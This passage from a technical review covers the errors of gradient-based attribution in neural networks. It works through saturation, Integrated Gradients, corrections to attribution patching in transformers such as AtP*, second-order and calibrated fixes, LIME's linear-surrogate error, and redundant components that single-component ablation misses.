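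Real networks often use smooth activation functions, whose gradients become small without reaching zero. For $f(x) = 1 - \exp(-5x)$ at $x = 1$, again with a baseline of 0, the true change is $1 - e^{-5} = 0.993$, but gradient × input gives $5e^{-5} = 0.034$. At $x = 0.1$, the true change is only 0.393, and gradient × input gives 0.303. Making the feature ten times larger more than doubles its contribution but cuts its score by a factor of nine. Someone comparing scores across inputs could wrongly conclude that the network relies on the feature less at $x = 1$ than at $x = 0.1$.

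### The Sensitivity axiom and the argument for a path

Sundararajan and colleagues formalized the requirement to avoid this failure as the Sensitivity axiom. If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. The plain gradient, gradient × input and guided backpropagation all violate Sensitivity.

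The sensitivity axiom is weaker than it may seem. In the smooth example, gradient × input satisfies it with a score of 0.034, which is about 29 times too small. Completeness is stricter because, when only one feature differs, it requires that feature's score to equal the change in output. Sensitivity also does not cover redundancy, which involves at least two differing features. Occlusion, for example, satisfies the axiom for every function even though it gives each redundant feature a score of zero.

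The case for integrating along a path is that an output cannot change between the baseline and the input without a non-zero slope somewhere on the way. The straight line is only one possible route. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, one can define

$$s_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

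and the scores are complete whichever path one takes. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike. This is a reason to prefer it, but it does not guarantee that every saturated feature gets credit.

Attribution methods can disagree about a saturated feature, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, but $x_2$ is saturated, so its gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, where $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$. The minimum therefore never depends on $x_2$, and the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 and 1. Shapley values average the two possible orders and give each feature 1/2. The Sensitivity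 axiom doesn't rule out any of these results because both features differ from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the results somewhat subjective.

*IG2* (2024) gives a similar example with a maximum instead of a minimum, where the straight-line path gives the smaller feature a score of zero. IG2 builds the path from the model's gradients and also replaces the baseline. The smaller feature then gets a non-zero score, but because both the path and the baseline changed, the example doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the path.

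### Flat stretches along the path

The model's output can be nearly flat along most of the path that Integrated Gradients uses, although the method is often described as a cure for saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this on three image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). For 2,500 images, they found the first point on the path from a zero baseline at which the logit had made 90 per cent of its total change. They then split the integral at that point and compared the attribution scores from the two parts.

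| Network | Fraction of the path needed for 90% of the change | Size of the later part's scores relative to the earlier part's |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

In Inception-v3, 72 per cent of the path accounts for the last tenth of the change, yet its scores are about two and a half times as large as those from the rest (measured by the square root of the sum of squares). Both facts can hold because an output that is flat along the path may still have large partial derivatives that cancel. Consider

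$$f(x) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1) + 3(x_1 - x_2)$$

at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and then stays constant. The first half contributes scores of 2 and −1, and the second half contributes 1.5 and −1.5, which sum to zero.

Those later scores are correct, because raising $x_1$ increases the output and raising $x_2$ lowers it throughout. A flat stretch of the path therefore does not imply that a feature is saturated, and a separate test is needed to decide whether the gradients there are noise.

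Miglani and colleagues ran such a test by replacing pixels with the zero baseline, a uniform grey, in order of their scores. They measured the area between the curves for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and the highest-ranked first, where a larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the areas were 0.284 for the early part of the path, 0.157 for the late part and 0.249 for the whole. The other two networks gave the same order. This supports their proposal, Split Integrated Gradients, which discards the late part and keeps 90 per cent of the total. The test may favour the early part somewhat, since greying out pixels moves the image towards the baseline, and the early gradients are taken near that baseline.

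*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes the same observation about where the informative gradients lie. In its illustration, the gradient taken 2 per cent of the way along the path gives a good map on its own. Miglani and colleagues suggest plotting the output along the path before trusting the average.

The choice of which output to explain can add further saturation. A classifier's final softmax turns logits into probabilities, and the derivative of a class's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.99 this is about 0.01, so a feature that strongly affects the logit can look unimportant when the analyst explains the probability. For this reason, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", which introduced DeepLIFT, recommends explaining the logit.

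### Saturated attention

Transformers also have a softmax inside every attention head, where an analyst can't avoid it by choosing a different output. For a single query token, let $e_j$ be the attention score for token $j$, $A_j$ the resulting weight, and $h_j = \partial f/\partial A_j$ the effect of that weight on the output. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient for an attention score as

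$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(h_j - h_k).$$

Suppose one token takes nearly all the weight. For that token, every $A_k$ in the sum is close to zero. For any other token, $A_j$ itself is close to zero. The gradient therefore vanishes for all the tokens at once, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to training as well. (The gradient also vanishes when the $h_j$ are all similar, but that is a case of redundancy.)

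If only one attention score varies, its weight is a sigmoid of that score. Suppose the score is 6 above the sigmoid's midpoint on the clean prompt and 6 below it on the corrupted one. The head then moves almost all its attention away from the token, and the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope on the clean prompt is 0.0025, so a linear estimate of the change is $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.03$, about 3 per cent of the true value.

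Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found evidence of this in the language model Pythia-12B. One prompt gave Barcelona as the city and the other gave Beijing, and the model had to name the country. They patched activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean run and ranked every query, key, value and head output by its true effect. They compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching, using gradients from the clean run. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. In many of these cases, patching changed the attention weights substantially.

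Such false negatives are worse than false positives in practice. An analyst can expose a false positive by patching the top-ranked components one at a time, but finding a false negative may require patching every component. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations.

The correction by Kramár and colleagues, part of a method named AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and linearises only what follows. For a query, it has four steps:

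1. Run the corrupted prompt and store its queries.
2. Run the clean prompt and store its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights $A^{\text{patch}}$.
4. Multiply the change in weights by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights:

$$s_q = \sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{patch}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k}.$$

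In the sigmoid example, the estimate now uses the full change of −0.995 instead of −0.03. Correcting a key also requires summing over queries, because every query that attends to the key's token uses it. Computing these sums naively for all keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key alters only one attention score per query and scales that query's other attention weights by the same factor, so the time can be quadratic. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

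On the city prompts the correction removed many of the false negatives. That is stronger evidence for saturation as the cause than the colour-coded rankings alone, since the correction changes only how the estimate treats the softmax. (AtP\* also addresses false negatives that arise when direct and indirect effects cancel.)

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) integrates through the same softmax. The method scales a token's attention scores up from zero to their actual values and averages the softmax's gradient over 64 steps. At zero, every token has equal weight, so the path starts outside the saturated region. The method divides an existing attention weight among the components that produced the scores, whereas AtP\* estimates the effect of replacing one query or key.

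*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to the network downstream of the patched component, across five model families with up to 9 billion parameters. It concludes that local corrections, including AtP\*'s correction at the softmax, are structurally incomplete. AtP\* does linearise everything after the attention weights, so flat regions later in the network can still distort its estimates. But Zhang and Wang did not run AtP\*, and they patched head outputs and neurons instead of queries and keys. A head's output is computed after that head's softmax, so their measurements don't show how much error the query and key correction removes.

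### Path averaging in language models

The other repair, averaging over a path, came to language models through circuit discovery, the search for a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection with one gradient. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages gradients taken at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

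One of their reasons applies when analysts quantify a patch's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. With no patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection in the model. EAP would therefore score every connection zero, however much the true effects differ. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blended inputs, where the divergence is no longer at its minimum.

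On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour as well as EAP's or better. EAP-IG's scores also correlated more strongly with those from activation patching. But the total error of its scores was not consistently lower, and EAP better matched activation patching's ranking of all connections. EAP-IG's advantage was in the few highest-ranked connections, which matter most for a circuit.

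*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports flat stretches in GPT-2 small like those Miglani and colleagues found in image classifiers. For one connection, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. The paper's method, also called EAP-GP, chooses each step from the model's own gradients. On a task where the model must work out who receives an object, keeping 2.5 per cent of the connections preserved 56.9 per cent of the original performance with EAP, 62.4 per cent with EAP-IG and 80.1 per cent with EAP-GP. EAP-GP took 233 seconds, against 50 for EAP-IG. It also multiplies the average gradient by the total difference in activation, instead of multiplying each gradient by its own step, so on a curved path it loses the guarantee of completeness that motivated path methods.

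Benchmark results for models of up to 8 billion parameters confirm that the path between the two endpoints affects whether averaging helps. Edin and colleagues report a score that rewards circuits of many different sizes for preserving the model's output. Random selection averages 0.27 and EAP averages 0.93. Blending the two inputs raises the average to 1.56, with an improvement in all 11 combinations of model and task. Blending internal activations between the same endpoints gives 1.30 and does worse than plain EAP in four of the 11. Edin and colleagues' own method reaches 2.13, but it also corrects for redundancy and layer normalisation, so its gain does not measure the effect of saturation alone.

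Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, go further and train the scores. Their method learns which components to keep when it replaces the others with activations from a second input. They prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a form of Integrated Gradients, with the path weighted by how many components the method keeps. With full training, the method ranked first on the same benchmark's hidden test set, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. This suggests that one pass of averaging leaves much room for improvement, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

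For a single component, integrating the gradient exactly between its two activations would give the true effect of the patch. Zhang and Wang tested a ten-point approximation for attention heads and measured the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the task of identifying who receives an object, the approximation cut the error from 18.1 to 3.3 per cent in GPT-2 and from 14.8 to 3.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.7 to 63.9 per cent. Either ten points are too few to capture an abrupt change there, or the two calculations differ for a reason unrelated to flat gradients.

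## Error from replacing a network with a linear approximation

A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a finite change if the slope stays constant throughout the change. Under saturation, the slope at the input is much smaller than the slopes between the input and the baseline. But a slope can also be too large or have the wrong sign in a function with no flat region. Taylor's theorem describes all of these errors with one formula, and some corrections for attribution patching come directly from it.

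### What the gradient leaves out

Let $a$ be the present value of a feature or component, possibly a vector, and let $\delta$ be the change that removes or patches it. With everything else fixed, define $g(t) = f(a + t\delta)$. The true effect of the change is $g(1) - g(0)$, and the linear estimate is $g'(0) = \nabla f(a) \cdot \delta$. Integration by parts connects the two:

$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\, g''(t)\, dt, \qquad g''(t) = \delta^\top H(a + t\delta)\, \delta.$$

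Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If it were constant along the path, the integral would equal $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$. Any variation in $H$ adds a remainder $\Phi$, so the linear approximation error is

$$f(a+\delta) - f(a) - \nabla f(a)\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H(a)\, \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L\|\delta\|^3 \int_0^1 (1-t)\,t\,dt = L\|\delta\|^3/6$. Doubling $\delta$ doubles the linear estimate, quadruples the curvature term (if $H$ is the same) and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

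When a function saturates, most of the error is in the remainder after the curvature term. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \exp(-5x)$, removing $x = 1$ changes the output by −0.993, while the gradient predicts −0.034. Adding the curvature term, $-\tfrac{25}{2}e^{-5} = -0.084$, brings the estimate only to −0.118, because the slope and curvature are both small at $x = 1$. The problem is worse with a ReLU, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend and doesn't exist at the bend. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient and the curvature term are both zero, and the cubic bound doesn't apply.

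### A product of two copies of one input

High curvature without flatness is common in transformers because they multiply activations together. Edin and colleagues give an example based on an attention score, where the query and the key both depend on the same input $X$. If $X = 3$, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5, then the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Replacing $X$ with zero lowers the product by 180.

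The product rule gives a gradient of $4 \cdot 15 + 12 \cdot 5 = 120$. The linear estimate of the drop is $3 \cdot 120 = 360$, twice the true value. Each term in the gradient attributes the whole product to $X$ because it holds the other factor at its current value, but both factors fall together.

As a function of $X$, the product is $20X^2$, so its second derivative is 40 everywhere. With $\delta = -3$, the curvature term is $\tfrac12 \cdot 40 \cdot 9 = 180$. Adding it to the linear estimate of −360 gives −180, which is exact because the third derivative is zero. The slope at $X = 3$ is steep, so the error is not due to saturation. If the analyst instead takes the gradient on the corrupted run, where $X = 0$, the slope is zero, so the estimated effect of restoring $X$ is also zero. The linear method therefore estimates an effect of size 180 as either 360 or 0, depending on which run is used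 to compute the gradient.

Edin and colleagues correct the overcounting by dividing the gradient by two wherever a transformer multiplies two activations that both carry gradients. This correction is exact in their example only because the replacement value is zero. The table shows the drop in the product for three replacement values.

| Replacement for $X = 3$ | True drop | Linear estimate | Half the linear estimate | Linear estimate with curvature term |
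|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| 1 | 160 | 240 | 120 | 160 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 100 |

For a replacement value of 2, halving makes the estimate worse. Activation patching normally uses a value from another prompt, which is rarely zero.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang build a warning and a correction from the curvature term. The warning is a reliability score,

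$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla f(a) \cdot \delta|},$$

the size of the curvature term relative to the linear estimate. In the product example with a replacement value of zero, it is $360/720 = 0.5$, and the error is indeed half the estimate. For the saturated exponential it is $0.084/0.034 = 2.5$. That is a clear warning, even though adding the curvature term barely improves the estimate. On a completely flat stretch the score is zero divided by zero, so it gives no warning at all.

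The correction adds $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$ to the linear estimate. The full Hessian $H$ would be too large to compute, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. One backward pass computes $\nabla f$ and records the calculation, and a second differentiates $\nabla f \cdot \delta$ to get $H\delta$. On the language model Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

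For large patches, a multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and applies the gradient and curvature terms at the start of each. Each step's cubic remainder is $K^3$ times smaller, so the bound on the total over $K$ steps falls as $1/K^2$. For the exponential, five steps give a change of −0.867 and ten give −0.957, compared with the true −0.993.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in sizes from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to identify who receives an object, complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one, or recall a fact. The corrupted prompt had the names swapped in the first task and a random token in one position in the other two. The output was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as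 a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
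| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on the recipient task (0.765), but attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. An analyst who built a circuit from the top 20 heads would leave it out. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 flags the problem.

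On Pythia-410M's recipient task, the one-step correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the cubic remainder outweighs the curvature term, and using five steps does remove most of the added error. An analyst who doesn't have the true effects for comparison could treat a large gap between the one-step and five-step estimates as a warning.

The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain. If the function is smooth, both the multi-step correction and Integrated Gradients between a head's two activations must approach the true effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. Yet both level off at nearly the same large error. On Pythia-410M's recipient task, going from 10 to 35 points raised the error of Integrated Gradients from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent, when it should have fallen. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from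 a difference between the effect that activation patching measured and the effect that the two approximations converge to, rather than from curvature.

Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both the five-step correction and ten-point Integrated Gradients. With equal compute, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks and the correction did better on the other two. The claim that the correction beats Integrated Gradients with 3.5 times less compute compares it with the 35-point version on Pythia-410M, where the 35-point version did worse than the 10-point version.

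On Llama-3.1-8B, ten-point Integrated Gradients would take an estimated 25 days of GPU time per task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on the larger models. It handles all components in two backward passes per prompt, then takes each component's share of one combined product $H\delta$. That share includes cross terms between components, which are absent when only one component is patched. For $f = a_1 a_2$, with both activations going from 1 to 0, the linear estimate for patching $a_1$ alone is −1, which is correct. The share from the combined product adds $\tfrac12$, giving an incorrect estimate of $-\tfrac12$. Avoiding the cross terms requires a separate second pass for each component, which removes much of the time saving.

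Zhang and Wang propose computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. On GPT-2's recipient task, they report 97 per cent of the full improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. However, the score's numerator is twice the size of the one-step correction, so an analyst who has the score has already computed the correction. The score is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or patch exactly. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

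Accurate scores for single components also don't guarantee a better circuit. On the benchmark that rewards circuits for preserving the model's output, the five-step correction beat EAP-IG in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the recipient task, it scored 2.15 and EAP-IG scored 3.29. Edin and colleagues' method finds good circuits despite having larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks in Zhang and Wang's test. The method is meant to estimate the effect of perturbing several components together, which a test of isolated patches doesn't measure.

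### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error does not arise in the first nonlinear step after the patched component, so an analyst could not remove most of it by recomputing that step exactly and keeping the gradient for the rest. For neurons, they compared the second derivative of the output, $d^2 f/dz^2$, with the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, $\varphi''(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input. Across three models, the output's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on $\varphi''(z)$ produced errors above 750 per cent.

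The chain rule shows a weakness in this comparison. With $y = \varphi(z)$,

$$\frac{d^2 f}{dz^2} = \frac{df}{dy}\,\varphi''(z) + \frac{d^2 f}{dy^2}\,\varphi'(z)^2.$$

The first term is the local contribution, and the second comes from the rest of the network. The local contribution is $\varphi''(z)$ multiplied by $df/dy$, the neuron's influence on the output, which varies in size and sign across neurons. Leaving out $df/dy$ could eliminate the correlation even if the second term were zero.

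Measurements by Kramár and colleagues suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35 per cent for activations just before the activation function and 4 per cent for activations just after it. In Pythia-2.8B the figures were 35 and 6 per cent. Only the activation function lies between the two places. A true patch gives the same result at either place, and they use the later one because the output depends on it more linearly. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because a head's output enters the rest of the network through addition and any curvature must therefore come from later steps.

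Layer normalisation looked like a strong candidate for one of those steps. It divides by the size of the whole vector, so its derivative is zero when a patch changes only the vector's length. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the varying standard deviation in the normalisation layers with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and briefly trained the model after each replacement so it could adapt. For GPT-2 Small this took 300 training steps. As a control, they gave a second copy the same amount of training but kept its normalisation.

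They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts from the recipient task, replacing the whole vector that enters each layer. They expected normalisation to do the most harm with these large patches, but removing it brought no improvement. Total absolute error per layer rose by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

Removing normalisation did eliminate the error in another common method, which estimates a component's direct effect on the logits by holding the final normalisation's scale fixed. For attention heads, that error fell from 49 per cent of the average effect in the original model to zero. Attribution patching's error in the altered model must therefore come from other sources, such as softmax, products of queries and keys, or activation functions. Normalisation may still have contributed to the error in the original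 model, because the altered one could have developed stronger nonlinearities elsewhere as it adapted. The control shows the effect of extra training but can't rule this out. The result also covers only one small model and one task.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

An analyst can also correct attribution patching without knowing what causes its errors, as long as they follow a pattern. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports two such patterns. Many components have errors of the same sign within a single prompt, and the same component tends to have a similar error across prompts for one task. The paper's method, Guided-AP, uses a few exact patches to estimate these shared errors.

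On a single prompt it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component.
2. Patch a small sample of components exactly, drawn equally from large, medium and small estimates.
3. Add the median error of this sample to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP had a lower average error in Gemma-2-9B than a baseline that spent the same running time on exact patches of the largest estimates and left the others uncorrected. The error was 17 per cent lower on the recipient task, 20 per cent lower on subject-verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual recall. Both approaches were accurate. Guided-AP's remaining error was about 1 per cent of the total size of the effects, and both found nearly all of the ten most important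 neurons. The improvement therefore matters more for the many small effects than for identifying the main components.

The sample has to represent typical components. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on Gemma's recipient task.

To estimate average effects over many prompts, Guided-AP measures errors on a separate set of calibration prompts, averages them for each attention head, and adds the result to that head's average estimate. On factual recall in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent, without any exact patches on the prompts under analysis. This figure is not comparable with the 17 to 26 per cent from the single-prompt test, because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching, which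 is much weaker than the baseline used there. Calibration also requires extra computation. Zhang and colleagues project that, where the correction helps, it makes up for this computation after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

Averaging over prompts might not remove the error. In Taylor's formula, reversing a patch by swapping the clean and corrupted values changes the sign of the linear estimate but not of $\delta^\top H \delta$ for a given Hessian. The linear estimates for opposite patches can therefore cancel in the average while their curvature terms add up. Zhang and colleagues also tried a correction based only on estimates of that curvature. It reduced the error on factual recall by 46 per cent, so curvature at the starting point seems to account for a large part of the average error in those models, but not for most of the error that exact measurements can correct.

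A learned correction can also make estimates less accurate. On the recipient task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error of the average effects by 52 per cent. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The calibration procedure measures heads with large estimates first, so a head's recorded errors may come from unusual prompts. Zhang and colleagues consider this selection bias a likely cause of the increase. They found no clear benefit from the correction on subject-verb agreement.

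### When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

Even a small linear approximation error can hide a component if the component's direct and indirect effects on the output have opposite signs. A component affects the output directly, because later layers add to its contribution without erasing it, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90 per cent too low.

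This is the second source of false negatives that Kramár and colleagues address in AtP\*, alongside saturated attention. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution. If $s_c^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate for component $c$ with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new score is

$$s_c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|s_c^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

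Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the component's own layer leaves nothing, which is why the formula divides by $L-1$. Blocking any of the other ten layers leaves the estimate at 0.1. The score is $(10 + 10 \times 0.1)/11 = 1$. It equals the true effect only by coincidence, and with 36 layers it would be 0.38. That is still almost four times the original estimate, which may be enough for the analyst to notice the component.

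On the city prompts in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. To check whether cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Two of the three worst cases had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, so their indirect effects must have cancelled most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate needs another explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

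GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation. It also discards the sign of the effect and can give a high score to a component whose effects truly cancel, a false positive that an exact patch would expose. GradDrop helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for single pairs.

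Zhang and Wang compared their one-step correction with attribution patching and a method they call AtP\* on attention heads in Pythia-410M. The median-scale errors were 4.4 per cent for attribution patching, 2.9 for AtP\* and 1.0 for the one-step correction. But they wrote their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its GradDrop as suppressing gradients for components whose activation region changes. The original GradDrop blocks gradients one layer at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how well it handles cancellation.

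### The same error in linear surrogates

LIME fits a line to outputs in a neighbourhood instead of taking the slope at one point, but the line still has error if the function is curved. For a function of one feature with constant second derivative $h$, the best line fitted to samples made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$ has the same slope as the gradient at $x$. Its root-mean-square error is $|h|\sigma^2/\sqrt{2}$, which grows with the square of the typical distance $\sigma$ from $x$, as in Taylor's formula.

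For the product $20X^2$ at $X = 3$, this version of LIME gives a slope of 120 however wide the neighbourhood is. With $\sigma = 1$, the fitted line accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the sampled outputs ($R^2$), but it predicts a drop of 360 when $X$ goes to zero. A good fit near the input is therefore no evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing a feature. The version of LIME that switches features on and off compares $X = 3$ directly with $X = 0$ and gives the correct drop of 180, but it has a fitting error when features interact.

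In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) use Taylor's theorem to explain why narrowing the neighbourhood improves the fit. Narrowing it also makes the coefficients less stable from one random sample to the next, because the points that carry weight lie closer together. In their one-feature test, $R^2$ fell and stability rose as the neighbourhood widened. OptiLIME searches for the widest neighbourhood that still reaches a chosen $R^2$, such as 0.9.

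A very narrow neighbourhood causes a separate problem by pushing LIME's coefficients towards zero. LIME's default regression penalises large coefficients, and this penalty dominates when nearly all samples have tiny weights. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports scores of exactly zero for a wine dataset at a kernel width of 0.1, compared with LIME's default of 0.75. A reader could easily mistake these zeros for evidence that the features don't matter. The paper also reports that the fitted line accounted for at most 60 per cent of the model's local variability.

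Besides curvature, the way a method encodes its inputs can cause a poor fit. The standard version of LIME for tabular data sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that this version's local error generally stays above zero even when the model is linear. The bins discard information that a linear fit to the original values would have used.

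A more flexible surrogate can follow some of the curvature. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) argue that simple surrogates such as linear models can miss a model's non-linear decision boundaries and so give explanations that fit it poorly. They instead use a decision tree, with its sharp splits made smooth and trainable, and report closer fits on several tabular datasets. The explanation can then include the tree's rules, but reducing the tree to one score per feature again leaves out how the features interact.

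## Redundancy and interaction between inputs or components

The corrections for attribution patching all aim to recover the true effect of changing a single component, but that effect can itself be misleading. If a network holds the same information in two places, removing either copy alone changes nothing, so even an exact measurement gives both copies a score of zero.

### Either input is enough

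Two parts of a network are redundant if the output needs at least one of them but not both, which is an OR relation. A simple example is $f(x) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if either input alone drops to zero. In an AND relation, such as $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the output needs both inputs. The table compares these two relations with a plain average, where the inputs don't interact.

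| Score for each input at $(1, 1)$ | OR: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | AND: $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | Average: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise in output when one input joins the baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR function, the first input added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input's Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compute an average slope of 1/2 between the baseline and the input, as they do for the saturated function of one feature.

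Occlusion measures the exact effect of removing one input, which here is zero. A better estimate of that effect, such as one with a second-order correction, would only come closer to zero. In the AND function, occlusion counts the joint effect once for each input, as in the study-room example.

In the OR case, which philosophers call overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is rare among everyday events but very common in neural networks, so methods that ablate one part at a time probably miss more components than their users expect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They show that a component's measured effect includes terms for how that effect depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2,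 activation patching either missed components that matter only under certain conditions or overstated their effects.

The third row of the table suggests a partial remedy, which is to run activation patching in both directions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that corrupting components in a clean run finds all the members of an AND relation but not of an OR relation. Restoring components in a corrupted run does the reverse, and both directions find components whose effects simply add. Running both therefore separates the three cases without testing combinations of components. The two runs must use matching thresholds, or the procedure will mistake some additive components for members of an AND or OR relation.

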